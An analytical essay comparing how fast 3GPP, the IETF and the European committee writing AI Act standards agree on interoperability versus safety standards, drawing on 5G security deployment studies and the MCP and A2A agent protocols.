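|---|---|
| All published documents, with controls | 7.8 |
| Only documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 |
| Similar documents within the same committee | 5.4 |
| Correction for documents that changed category | 12.3 |

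The correction in the last row accounts for authors who might give up on a contested standard and publish it without endorsement. It uses formal words such as "must" and "shall" in the first draft as a sign of the authors' original intent.

The effect was largest for applications and data transport, where companies were inventing new products, and close to zero for routing, where the basic protocols were already established. This fits the idea that firms fight when a standard threatens something they have just invested in. The evidence on patents is weaker. Committees whose authors' employers held more patents were slower to agree on standards, but the gap between endorsed and unendorsed documents hardly changed.

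The design supports a causal claim better than Rosa's does because it has a control group. It still depends on the assumption that nobody delays an unendorsed document for commercial reasons. If some firms do, the true effect of conflict is larger than the estimate.

### How both results can be true

Rosa asked what happens when firms that are already competing put in more work, while Simcoe asked what happens when a committee becomes more commercial. A patent can give its owner both a reason to send engineers and a reason to reject a rival's design. Rosa's model includes only the first reason, so it could not have shown that patents cause deadlock, and Simcoe did not measure how much work each firm put in.

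In Simcoe's bargaining model, members should settle sooner when a standard becomes more valuable to everyone, because they lose more with each month of delay. They should hold out longer if the gap between winning and losing grows. The speed of agreement therefore depends on how the rewards are divided as well as how large they are. In mobile telecoms, a firm that loses a technical dispute can still sell phones, chips or base stations, so the gap is smaller than it would be if the winner took the whole market.

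Compensation seems to matter too, as Simcoe's model predicts. At the IETF, standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer than those with only commercial authors, measured relative to unendorsed documents. Simcoe suggests that such authors have fewer concessions to offer, because they cannot trade patents or favours across several committees. Within individual committees, the estimate falls to three months and might be due to chance.

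3GPP's large members are well placed to trade concessions because they meet in many working groups over successive releases, and many of them cross-license their patents. A company that gives way on one feature can ask for support on another. The division of the 5G channel codes between two camps was such a trade, whatever its technical merits.

In a rough comparison of the two studies, the average 3GPP specification in Rosa's 2023 version took 724 days and the average IETF standard took 774. Many of the 3GPP specifications were updates of existing text, whereas the IETF standards were new protocols, so if anything the comparison overstates 3GPP's relative speed. 3GPP is productive, but it does not seem to write individual documents unusually fast.

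### Rival standards

3GPP once had serious competitors. 3GPP2, founded in the same month as 3GPP in 1998, wrote the CDMA2000 family of 3G standards, and several regional bodies in Asia belonged to both partnerships. Ultra Mobile Broadband was meant to succeed CDMA2000, but its main sponsor, Qualcomm, stopped developing it in November 2008 in favour of LTE, 3GPP's 4G technology. 3GPP2 has been inactive since 2013. WiMAX, which grew out of the IEEE's work on wireless broadband, had commercial networks before LTE did, but operators eventually chose LTE over it too.

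A competing standard gives members a strong reason to hurry, since customers may buy something else before a late standard is ready. If this pressure sped 3GPP up, its releases should have come closest together when competition was fiercest. The table uses the starting years in Rosa's 2020 version and adds the opening of Release 21 in November 2025. The averages are approximate because they are calculated from whole years.

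| Releases | Starting years | Average months between starts |
|---|---|---|
| 99 to 8 | 1996 to 2006 | 24 |
| 8 to 13 | 2006 to 2012 | 14 |
| 13 to 16 | 2012 to 2017 | 20 |
| 16 to 21 | 2017 to 2025 | 19 |

The shortest gaps between the starts of 3GPP releases came when WiMAX and Ultra Mobile Broadband were competing with LTE or had recently lost to it. But CDMA2000 had been a competitor since the late 1990s, when the gaps were longest. 3GPP also kept starting a new release almost every year until 2012, well after Qualcomm had abandoned Ultra Mobile Broadband.

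Rivalry may have helped to bring 4G forward, but other changes happened at about the same time. 3GPP changed its freeze rules in 2008 and added working agreements in 2009, and smartphones were increasing the demand for mobile data. The dates are not enough to separate the effect of rivalry from the effects of these changes.

3GPP now has almost no competition for wide-area mobile networks. It has still kept to about 19 months between the starts of releases, so a regular schedule does not seem to require a rival body. When there were several bodies, a firm could take its design elsewhere, and Simcoe points out that such forum shopping can reduce the conflict inside each body. Now the conflict takes place inside 3GPP, and a firm whose design loses there has no other body to turn to. That may make the firm more willing to accept a compromise, but it also makes losing more damaging.

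The main alternative to 6G is now 5G, which the same companies sell, so most of them would lose less from a late 6G than they would have lost to WiMAX. This may be one reason they have been able to put off the decision on migration for so long.

### Do patents distort the choices?

Members who earn money from patents in the standard may push for technology because they own it, not because it is good. Rosa cites a study by Byeongwoo Kang and Rudi Bekkers that found what they call just-in-time patenting, in which companies applied for patents of low technical merit shortly before a standards meeting and then sent the inventors to negotiate the patented ideas into the text. Baron and Pohlmann (2013) add in *Who Cooperates in Standards Consortia* that competition to get patented technology into standards may lead firms to duplicate one another's research at considerable cost.

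By May 2014, Apple and Samsung had fought at least 50 lawsuits over smartphone patents, and Apple and Google 20, according to figures from Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole that Rosa quotes. Another study found that owners, especially small firms, are more likely to go to court over patents they have disclosed to a standards body.

Some evidence also suggests that the damage is limited. Marc Rysman and Simcoe studied four other standards bodies and concluded that these bodies tend to pick technologies that were already promising, though inclusion then makes a patent more valuable. Stephen Jones and colleagues found that companies in 3GPP cooperated more after a patent lawsuit. In Rosa's data, submitting more documents did not by itself win a firm more essential patents once the analysis accounted for firms' reasons for contributing. Royalties of around 3% of a phone's manufacturing cost have not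 kept smartphones from spreading.

None of this shows that 3GPP chooses the best technology. A patented idea can be promising and still be worse than a free one. Kang and Bekkers's evidence is the hardest to dismiss because it concerns behaviour just before the decisions. The objection is weaker on speed, because much of the litigation is about what a licence should cost, and companies can dispute that after the specification is finished. The system seems to produce earlier releases, but it also leads to some weaker technical choices and a long series of court cases.

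Rosa also looked for a trade-off between speed and quality, treating later updates to a specification as a sign that it was good enough to keep using. In the raw data, specifications that took longer got fewer updates and so scored slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for differences between specifications and between releases. Faster work therefore did not appear to lower quality, though the evidence is weak because an update may also repair a mistake.

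### Which features set the pace

Network effects alone cannot explain 3GPP's pace, because the IETF, a slower body, has them too. Its standards let machines connect, and its committees slowed down as the internet became more valuable. Although network effects do not produce a timetable, they are probably necessary, because without them firms could sell their products separately and would have less reason to come to the meetings.

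The shared loss from delay is a better candidate explanation. It gives even the losers of a technical argument a reason to let the work finish, and both Rosa's and Simcoe's models include it. It works together with the fixed release date, since a member that wants to sell new equipment in a given year has a reason to defend the date, and a member whose feature is late can try again in the next release. Releases came closer together around the 2008 rule change, which fits this explanation, although the closer spacing also coincided with the rivalry over 4G.

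Paid engineering labour probably affects the breadth of each release more than its speed. Patents help to pay for that labour but also give firms something to fight over, so their net effect on the pace is uncertain. FRAND makes agreement easier by leaving the price until later, and cross-licensing helps by giving firms whose proposals lose something in return. A standards body with patents but without these arrangements might well be slower than one with no patents.

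The ITU's deadlines and competition from other standards don't seem to be the main reasons 3GPP moves quickly. They can bring a new generation forward, but 3GPP has kept up its ordinary releases without a rival and mostly without an ITU deadline. Working agreements don't seem to be a main reason either, since 3GPP did without them for its first decade.

The third premise is therefore plausible when shared commercial loss, fixed dates and compromises that require firms to give up little occur together. The evidence for each condition on its own is weaker, because no study has compared 3GPP with a similar body that lacked just one of them, and several things changed at once in 3GPP's own history.

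## Interoperability standards and safety standards

3GPP's members lose sales when a specification is late, and this shared loss helps explain why they settle their disputes. Companies may not share such a loss when a safety standard is late, because they can often keep selling a product without an agreed safeguard and may earn more by doing so.

An interoperability standard lets products from different makers work together. A safety standard limits the harm a product does to its users or third parties. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, trace the difference to incentives. Interoperability standards involve network effects, where everyone gains by making the same choice, so the parties have a coordination problem. Standards that limit harm deal with costs that one party's activity imposes on others, such as pollution. Each party would like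 the others to pay for prevention, which creates a prisoner's dilemma.

Abbott and Snidal also separate the effects of technology from those of public policy. This gives four categories, shown here with Roberts and Ziosi's names for them.

| | Helps parties connect | Limits effects on others |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Technological interconnectivity, such as a common rail gauge | Physical externalities, such as limits on pollution |
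| Rules and dealings | Transactional interconnectivity, such as standard contracts | Policy externalities, such as shared rules where one country's law affects firms elsewhere |

A safety standard, as defined above, is slightly wider than a physical externality standard because it also covers harm to the product's own users. Customers may pay to avoid a danger they can see, which gives the maker a commercial reason to remove it. That incentive is largely missing when customers cannot see the danger, much as it is when a product harms strangers.

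Many standards combine interoperability and safety requirements. One document can specify both the shape of an electric plug, which makes it fit the socket, and its insulation, which prevents shocks. 3GPP's limits on radio interference are another mixed case. They are part of a specification for making phones and networks work together, but they restrict how much one company's phones can interfere with another party's system. This may help explain why a 2012 dispute over one of these limits was among the few that 3GPP settled by a vote.

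### Two firms choosing a design

Farrell and Simcoe's game is a coordination problem in which two firms prefer different designs but both want to agree. In the table, Firm 1 prefers X and Firm 2 prefers Y. Profits are in millions of euros, with Firm 1's first.

| | Firm 2 picks X | Firm 2 picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 picks X | 9, 6 | 1, 1 |
| Firm 1 picks Y | 1, 1 | 6, 9 |

If they agree on X, Firm 2 doesn't get the standard it prefers, but leaving would reduce its payoff from 6 to 1. The same is true of Firm 1 if they agree on Y. Either agreement is self-enforcing, so nobody has to inspect the products or threaten a fine. Before agreeing, each firm may still hold out for the extra 3 it would earn from its preferred standard.

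### Two firms deciding on a safeguard

Suppose two firms each earn 10 from a product that already works. A safeguard would cost each firm 4. Each firm that skips it causes accidents that cost both firms 3 each in lost customers.

| | Firm 2 installs | Firm 2 skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 installs | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Firm 1 skips | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |

If Firm 2 installs the safeguard, Firm 1 earns 7 by skipping it and 6 by installing it. If Firm 2 skips it, Firm 1 earns 4 by skipping and 3 by installing. Skipping is better by 1 in both cases, so both firms skip and earn 4 each. They would each have earned 6 if both had installed it. They could write a standard that requires the safeguard, but each would still have a reason to ignore it.

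This example is fairly optimistic, because the accidents hurt the firms too. If all the harm fell on outsiders, the firms would earn 10 each by skipping and 6 each by installing, so they would not want a standard, except perhaps a weak one to keep a regulator away.

### Speed, stringency and compliance

In the design example, delay costs both firms money, so they should settle quickly unless the gain from winning is large. In the safeguard example, each month without a standard saves them the cost of the safeguard, so a safety standard could be slow. But it could also be very fast if it requires little or if nobody expects to have to follow it. Speed is therefore a poor measure of success for safety standards.

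An interoperability standard has to be precise, because products built to different interpretations of it may not connect, but it doesn't have to be demanding. A safety standard can be precise and still set a low level of protection, and firms that would have to pay for more protection have a reason to ask for exceptions and options.

Interoperability and safety standards should differ most in compliance. A phone that uses the wrong radio signals fails immediately, in front of the customer, but a phone network may work well for years without a security feature. *Standards for Global Markets* (2010) notes that standards are voluntary unless a law or regulation adopts them, so a safety standard alone does not provide the enforcement it needs.

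### Changing the incentives

Outside pressure can change the safeguard example. The table shows what one firm earns in each situation.

| | Both install | It installs, rival skips | It skips, rival installs | Both skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Liability of 2 for skipping | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| A buyer moves orders worth 2 to the safer firm | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Accidents at either firm cost both firms 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

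With liability, a firm that skips the safeguard pays an average of 2 in damages, so installing it is better whatever the rival does. Any expected payment above 1 would be enough, because without liability a firm gained only 1 by skipping.

A large buyer can have the same effect even if it has to buy from somebody. If neither firm has the safeguard, the buyer doesn't move its orders, but the first firm to install it wins some of the other's business. Roberts and Ziosi describe industries in which a few large customers demand certificates from their suppliers. They expect this to work less well for AI, because companies in many sectors use the same models and no single group of customers has as much power.

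In the last row, the public cannot tell the firms' products apart, so one firm's accidents cost both firms 5 in lost trust, and accidents at the second firm add no further loss. If both firms install the safeguard, neither has reason to drop it, since its profit would fall from 6 to 5. But if neither has installed it, neither gains by going first, because it would pay for the safeguard and still suffer from its rival's accidents.

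Safety becomes a coordination problem only with this shared loss of trust. Each firm will install if it is confident enough that the other will. If the rival installs with probability p, installing earns 6p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + 5p, and skipping earns 5, so a firm should install only if p is above 80%. A written standard could help, but inspections that show what the rival has done would probably help more.

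A common standard is also useful when liability or a demanding buyer leads companies to adopt a safeguard, because courts and customers have to know what counts as the safeguard. In those cases, the motive comes from the liability or the buyer rather than the standard.

### Encrypting the subscriber's identity

3GPP offers a partial test of this, since it writes both interoperability and safety standards under the same rules and calendar. Its security specifications count as safety standards here because they protect phone users from attackers.

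Every SIM card holds a permanent number that identifies the subscription. Up to 4G, a phone could send this number unencrypted when a network asked for it, so an eavesdropper could collect it and follow the subscriber from place to place. 3GPP added an encrypted version, the Subscription Concealed Identifier or SUCI, in Release 15, the first 5G release. Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Subscriber Identifiers with Subscription Concealed Identifier (SUCI)*, a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, explain how it works:

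1. The home operator creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key and puts the public key on the SIM card.
2. The phone or SIM card combines the public key with a fresh key of its own and encrypts the part of the number that identifies the subscriber.
3. The phone sends the result. The country and operator codes stay readable, so that a foreign network knows where to forward the request.
4. The home network decrypts the number with its private key.

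The fresh key makes the result different each time, so an eavesdropper cannot use it to recognise the same subscriber again.

Phones and network equipment that comply with Release 15 have to support encryption of the subscriber's permanent number, but operators may leave it off. 3GPP's *Security requirements and features*, part of the 5G security specification, says that the number "should not" travel in clear text, which is a recommendation, and that phones "shall" support the null scheme, which is a requirement. The null scheme puts the number in the new message format without encrypting it. A network that never turns encryption on can therefore still connect every 5G phone.

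*Measuring the Deployment of 5G Security Enhancement* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), published three years after Release 15, reported that none of the three large Chinese operators tested encrypted the number. *Demystifying Privacy in 5G Stand Alone Networks* (Eleftherakis, Otim and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to report this encryption on a real network, a private 5G network run by a large operator in Spain.

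The latest results are better. In *5G-Shark*, Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues (2026) tested their own devices on commercial networks. On two operators' standalone 5G networks, the three devices that could connect all encrypted the number, except for a phone using an old SIM card on one of the networks. On non-standalone 5G, which attaches 5G radio to a 4G core network, all six devices tested revealed the number with all three operators' SIM cards.

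These studies cover a handful of operators in different countries, so they can't show how quickly use has spread worldwide. They suggest that the text was ready years before many subscribers benefited from it. Part of the delay came from operators choosing the quicker route to selling 5G, non-standalone networks, which lack the new core this feature needs. Both operators in *European 5G Security in the Wild* (2023) ran such networks and sent the permanent number unprotected. Eleftherakis and colleagues cite a standalone share of 38% for European 5G networks in 2022.

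### Required features and optional ones

Nie and colleagues also tested other features, using one phone model in Beijing over three days. Some of these concern integrity protection, which lets the receiver detect whether somebody has altered a message. Their results allow a comparison between the features 3GPP requires operators to use and those it leaves optional.

| Feature | Must operators use it? | Operators using it, out of 3 |
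|---|---|---|
| Integrity protection of core network signalling | Yes | 3 |
| Integrity protection of radio signalling | Yes | 3 |
| New temporary identity after registration | Yes | 3 |
| New temporary identity after the phone answers a page | Yes | 0 |
| Encryption of the full first message to the core network | Yes | 1 |
| Encryption of radio signalling | No | 3 |
| Encryption of core network signalling | No | 1 |
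| Encryption of user data | No | 1 |
| Integrity protection of user data | No | 0 |
| Encryption of the permanent identity | No | 0 |

The operators used the required features in 10 of 15 cases and the optional ones in 5 of 15, so a requirement seems to help but doesn't guarantee use. Use of the required features may vary partly because phones enforce some of them and not others. An ordinary phone refuses to continue if the network tries to leave signalling integrity off, except in an emergency, so an operator that broke this rule would lose its customers' connections at once. But a phone doesn't disconnect if the network keeps the same temporary identity for too long.

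The private Spanish networks show a similar pattern. Eleftherakis and colleagues report that in the best of three standalone networks, four of the five required protections worked and the fifth was weak. Encryption of radio signalling, which is optional, was off.

An operator can also technically follow the rule on temporary identities and lose much of its benefit. A network should change these identities so that nobody can link a subscriber's successive connections. Lasierra and colleagues found that one operator's standalone network assigned new values so close to the old ones that 96% of consecutive registrations remained linkable. On another operator's non-standalone network, which assigned values almost at random, the share was 7%. They attribute the difference to the operators' implementations, since 3GPP leaves the stronger methods of generating these values optional.

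CSRIC's *Report on Review and Recommendations on Optional Security Features in 3GPP Standards* (2020) defends leaving some security features optional. CSRIC, which advises the American telecoms regulator, the FCC, examined the 4G security specification that non-standalone 5G relies on. It argues that some features are relevant only to certain networks and that some duplicate other options. Export laws restrict some encryption, and some governments want to be able to turn a feature off. Operators also need to control how they introduce new features into running networks.

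These are reasonable explanations for having some options, but less convincing reasons to leave identity encryption off in an ordinary commercial network. CSRIC recommended no new regulation, and most of the 18 members of the working group that wrote the report came from operators and their suppliers. But according to Bartock and colleagues, a later CSRIC report, from 2021, recommended that American operators use identity encryption. Nie and colleagues went further and asked 3GPP to make the use of both identity encryption and integrity protection of user data mandatory.

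The results fit the safeguard example fairly well. To use the feature, an operator has to put keys on SIM cards and run the decryption, but most subscribers will never know whether it has. Equipment makers could agree to support the feature because the agreement did not force any operator to pay for using it.

### False base stations

A false base station imitates a real one so that nearby phones connect to it. Encrypting the permanent number limits what the attacker learns, but it doesn't stop the imitation. *Securing 5G Bootstrapping* (2025) identifies the root cause as the lack of base station authentication when a phone first connects.

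3GPP has long known about the problem of false base stations. During Release 15 it studied ways for phones to detect them but left these methods out of the binding text, according to StandICT.eu, which keeps a record of the follow-up project. That follow-up, 3GPP's *Study on 5G security enhancements against False Base Stations (FBS)* (2018), began that September with Release 16 as its target. Apple supplied the rapporteur, and at least 19 other members backed the study, including Huawei, Ericsson, Samsung, Vodafone and NIST.

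Release 16 ended in July 2020 with the study unfinished. The members adopted none of the study's proposed solutions in Release 17 either, as Ericsson (2022) reported. Outside the study, they did add one protection for the information that phones send about their capabilities. The study's non-binding report came under formal change control in June 2023, as part of Release 18. That was 57 months after 3GPP created the document, about as long as its members have allowed for the whole first 6G specification.

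The comparison is harsh, because a study can sit idle for months while delegates work on something else. The problem is also technically difficult. A base station would have to prove its identity to phones from every country before exchanging any keys with them, and a phone that required this proof could not use networks that had not yet upgraded. This conflict between safety and interoperability could have delayed agreement even if every member had wanted the protection equally.

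Members found it easier to agree on detection. Phones already send measurements of nearby base stations to the network, and an operator can search these for stations that should not be there. *Murat* (2021), which describes such a detector, reports that 3GPP put the idea into an annex of its 5G security specification, *Security architecture and procedures for 5G System*. The annex is informative, so nobody has to follow it. In it, 3GPP writes that a network "could" analyse the measurements "in an implementation specific way". 3GPP continues to work on related problems, and in Release 19, for example, it studied bidding-down attacks, which push a phone into using weaker security than it supports.

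3GPP finished its text on identity encryption on time, though it went largely unused for several years, but 3GPP has never issued binding text on authenticating base stations. The difference may be that 3GPP could make encryption optional for each operator. Optional authentication of base stations is much less useful, because an attacker can imitate a network that has not adopted it.

### Testing network equipment

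3GPP also writes security assurance specifications (SCAS), which describe how to test whether network equipment is secure. The GSMA uses them in its Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS). Auditors examine how a manufacturer develops and maintains its products, and a laboratory then tests the products against the relevant SCAS. One test for 5G base stations examines what happens to a signalling message that fails its integrity check.

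The GSMA launched NESAS in 2019, and by August 2020 Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and ZTE had all completed audits of their development processes. The scheme was voluntary, but these companies sell to a fairly small number of large operators, and governments were questioning the security of 5G suppliers at the time. Their quick response fits the buyer's row in the table. The tests came a little after the equipment they apply to. 3GPP wrote the SCAS for 5G base stations in Release 16, one release after the first 5G specifications.

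A common set of tests also saves manufacturers from meeting different requirements in each country, so they have their own reason to want one. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, this part of the scheme addresses a policy externality.

NESAS is better suited to finding bad equipment than bad configuration. All three Chinese operators could have bought equipment that passed every test and still sent subscribers' permanent numbers unencrypted, because the operator decides whether to turn encryption on. The GSMA tries to deal with this through advice. It publishes a guide to 5G security, which had reached 122 pages by July 2024, and it told Nie and colleagues that it would discuss their findings with the operators. Neither the guide nor the discussions would give an operator the kind of commercial reason to act that losing an order gives a manufacturer.

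### Emergency calls and public warnings

One objection to this division is that an interoperability standard can include safety features. When every phone and network has to follow the same specification, adding a safety function to that specification may cost little, and the function then reaches the whole world with the next generation of equipment.

Emergency calls are a good example of a safety feature that depends on interoperability. Someone who has an accident abroad may have a phone that no local network recognises. The phone has to mark the call as an emergency so that the network skips its usual checks. This needs a common signal, which 3GPP is well placed to define. Phone makers have little reason to resist, since a phone that cannot make emergency calls would be hard to sell.

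3GPP's standards make it technically possible for a network to complete emergency calls from phones it cannot authenticate. In the United States, it is the FCC that requires operators to carry these 911 calls for free.

The example also shows that safety features can conflict. A network without keys for a phone cannot protect its call in the usual way. *Towards Operator-Empowered Vulnerability Hotfixing for 5G Radio Access Networks* (2026) explains that attackers can exploit the limited mode for emergency calls, which uses null encryption and null integrity protection. The paper suggests that operators with no legal duty to support such calls could disconnect the phone instead. For a public network with that duty, accepting the weaker protection is clearly better than refusing the call.

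Public warning messages fit the objection even better. A network can broadcast one message about an earthquake or a flood to every suitable phone in an area, including visitors' phones, without needing anyone's number. 3GPP requires networks to deliver the first earthquake and tsunami alert within four seconds. No private scheme could easily reach so many makes of phone so quickly. Governments want the service and can ask operators to provide it, which gives operators a reason to adopt the common format. Authentication is again the weak point. Phones generally display a warning without verifying who sent it, so a false base station could send a false alarm.

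The objection is therefore partly right. An interoperability standard can carry a safety feature to billions of devices at little extra cost, and 3GPP also did this for identity encryption. Whether companies use the feature depends on what happens if they leave it out. Regulators require emergency calling, and phones won't connect without signalling integrity.

3GPP could try to support identity encryption in the same way by requiring phones to reject the null scheme outside emergencies. Operators would then have to turn encryption on to keep their customers connected. People with old SIM cards, like the one in Lasierra and colleagues' test, would be harmed first, because they would lose 5G service until their operator sent them a new card.

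## How fast AI standards have moved

Companies and committees have been writing interoperability and safety standards for AI at the same time. The protocols that connect AI agents to other software are interoperability standards, and the European standards for the EU's AI Act are mostly safety standards. The protocols have moved much faster, as we would expect if commercial incentives determine speed. But they are also much smaller, and for each of the two main protocols, a single company wrote the first version.

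### Protocols for AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses other software to carry out a task, for example by searching a company's files. Without a common protocol, developers must write a separate connector for each combination of AI application and tool, so connecting 10 applications to 50 tools could take 500 connectors. With a common protocol, developers only have to add support for it once to each application and each tool, for a total of 60 implementations.

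Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), on 25 November 2024. A typical exchange has four steps:

1. The AI application connects to a server, a program that gives access to the tool, and the two settle which version and optional features they will use.
2. The application asks what tools are available. The server returns the name of each one, a description and the inputs it needs.
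3. The model picks a tool, and the application sends the request.
4. The server runs the tool and returns the result.

If either side gets the format wrong, the call usually fails and the developer notices straight away.

OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, announced support for MCP in March 2025, four months after publication, and Google followed in April. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. OpenAI and Google adopted MCP before it moved to a neutral organization, so the move cannot explain why they adopted it.

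Google published Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that connects AI agents to one another, on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies. Each agent publishes a "card" listing what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and receives updates until the task is finished. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation eleven weeks later, in June. IBM had launched a competing protocol that spring, and its team merged that work into A2A in August.

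Both protocols changed quickly. The first four versions of MCP came out in November 2024 and in March, June and November 2025, three to five months apart. Some changes reversed earlier ones. The March version let an application bundle several requests into one message, and the June version removed this feature. Software developers can adapt to such changes more easily than a mobile operator with thousands of base stations in the field.

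Neither protocol began as a consensus standard in the sense of Guide 2. A single company wrote each one, and other companies could choose whether to adopt it. In Farrell and Simcoe's terms, the extra gain from winning was small, because neither protocol earns its author royalties and AI companies compete mainly on their models. The other companies therefore had little reason to hold out for their own designs.

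### The European standards for the AI Act

The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. The detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from the European standards bodies. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity". As the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, it is then up to the authorities to show that the system breaks the rules.

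CEN and CENELEC, two bodies made up of national standards organisations, are responsible for the work. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The dates below come mainly from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, and from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

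| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| April 2025 | JTC 21 misses the original deadline |
| August 2025 | JTC 21 misses the extended deadline |
| October 2025 | A working group agrees on the draft of EN 18286, on quality management |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| October 2026 | The Commission lists EN 18286 in the Official Journal |

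As of late October 2026, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the AI Act, and the other requested standards were still in development. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, including governance, documentation and control of a system over its life, but it does not specify how accurate a system has to be. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first building blocks for a wider set of standards on risk management, cybersecurity and other subjects.

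The first standard took 38 months from request to adoption, and 41 months until it had legal effect. A 3GPP release, which contains hundreds of documents, takes about as long.

Disagreement accounts for only part of the 41 months. For the first 14, the drafters had no final law to write to. The working group took another 15 to agree on the text, which it did unanimously on 14 October 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a bulletin on JTC 21. Although nobody in the group objected to the draft, it then took exactly a year to pass through public enquiry, approval and the Commission's review and acquire legal force.

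### Why the other standards are late

JTC 21 could not simply adopt the existing management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies had published in December 2023. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* recounts that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that this standard did not fully match the Act. The standard's goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system that the Act requires. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards jointly with the international bodies.

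At the committee's November 2025 plenary, the Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. About 200 people had registered, ETUC reported, whereas 3GPP can gather some 1,500 experts in one place. The group writing the standard on datasets was still asking for more contributions. A presentation to the Council of the EU asked national bodies to support newly appointed experts and ensure high-quality comments, which suggests that inexperience was a problem as well as the shortage of experts.

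The Commission's explanation is plausible, but it omits the Commission's own role. The Commission requested the standards more than a year before the law was final, and it checks whether the drafts fit the law. When it reviewed the cybersecurity draft in late 2025, it found that the draft needed so many improvements that the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. 3GPP has no comparable step, because its regional partners have agreed not to change the technical content.

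In December 2025 the draft standard on risk management was well advanced, but the working group was still finishing its review of more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text and clarifying which organisations the standard would apply to. It had already set aside a catalogue of risks to save time.

The structure of the standards kept changing too. In late 2025, JTC 21 planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one document and send it to public enquiry in January. A 2026 list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, shows three separate documents on those subjects, all still in development. By then JTC 21 had published a standard on the competences of professional AI ethicists, a subject outside the ten areas the Commission lists.

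### The measures of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC's technical boards, which oversee the committees, stepped in that autumn. On 30 September they put new projects unrelated to the Commission's request on hold. Two weeks later they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package, meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. It changed two things:

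- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see them for information and final comments.
- If the public enquiry on a draft ended in a positive vote, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual second vote. They would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version.

Several of the people most closely involved opposed the decision, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). Peter Brown, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, accused the two bodies of abandoning consensus and giving the work to a smaller, less accountable group. Brown also reported that the international AI committee had paused its parallel development with Europe in response. The pause does not seem to have stopped every joint project,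 since ETUC still listed some that December, including one on logging events in AI systems.

CEN and CENELEC replied that the enquiry would remain open to everyone and that the measure was temporary. The chair of JTC 21 also drew up an implementation plan meant to address the experts' concerns.

That reply does not fully answer the objection. Guide 2 requires an effort to reconcile conflicting arguments, and it is hard to see how postponing an objection until after publication meets that requirement. 3GPP also postpones work, but it normally leaves features that are not ready out of the release. CEN and CENELEC would instead publish the disputed text, which could give companies a legal presumption that they comply.

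The working group agreed on the text of EN 18286 as the boards were meeting, so the standard cannot be used to judge the small drafting group. The last quarter of 2026 is nearly over, and the package has not produced all the promised standards.

In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge (2026) see a wider dilemma. The EU wants private bodies to write the technical rules because they have the expertise, but the rules are too political for it to give up control. Hennessy and Mügge argue that the EU has robust ways to intervene, but that using them may damage the legitimacy of European standard-setting.

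Outsiders have had trouble following the work because drafts in progress are confidential. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent. According to the Ombudsman, the complainant behind the inquiry had asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for one working group's agendas and minutes. In 3GPP, by contrast, anyone can read the companies' proposals.

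### When the law waits for the standard

Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, such as machinery, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The EU published the change on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original August 2026 deadline, and gave the lack of standards as one of the reasons.

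The EU therefore kept the list of standards and moved the date, which is nearly the opposite of how 3GPP treats late features.

The postponement was probably sensible for companies that wanted to comply. White writes in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, a report on a 2026 summit, that some European organisations said they could not comply effectively without the promised standards. The law had given those companies a commercial reason to want a safety standard. But a deadline that moves when the standard is late puts little pressure on anyone who prefers to wait. The Commission's first proposal, in November 2025, would have gone further by making the start of the rules depend on the availability of standards and other support, but the law as adopted sets calendar dates.

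Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that companies write their own standards where none exist. If a government agency uses AI to look for benefit fraud and no standard gives an acceptable rate of false accusations, the agency or its supplier writes down its own, and a court may later use that document to judge whether the system complied. In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority, which used a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, and no published standard gave anyone an external reason to stop it earlier.

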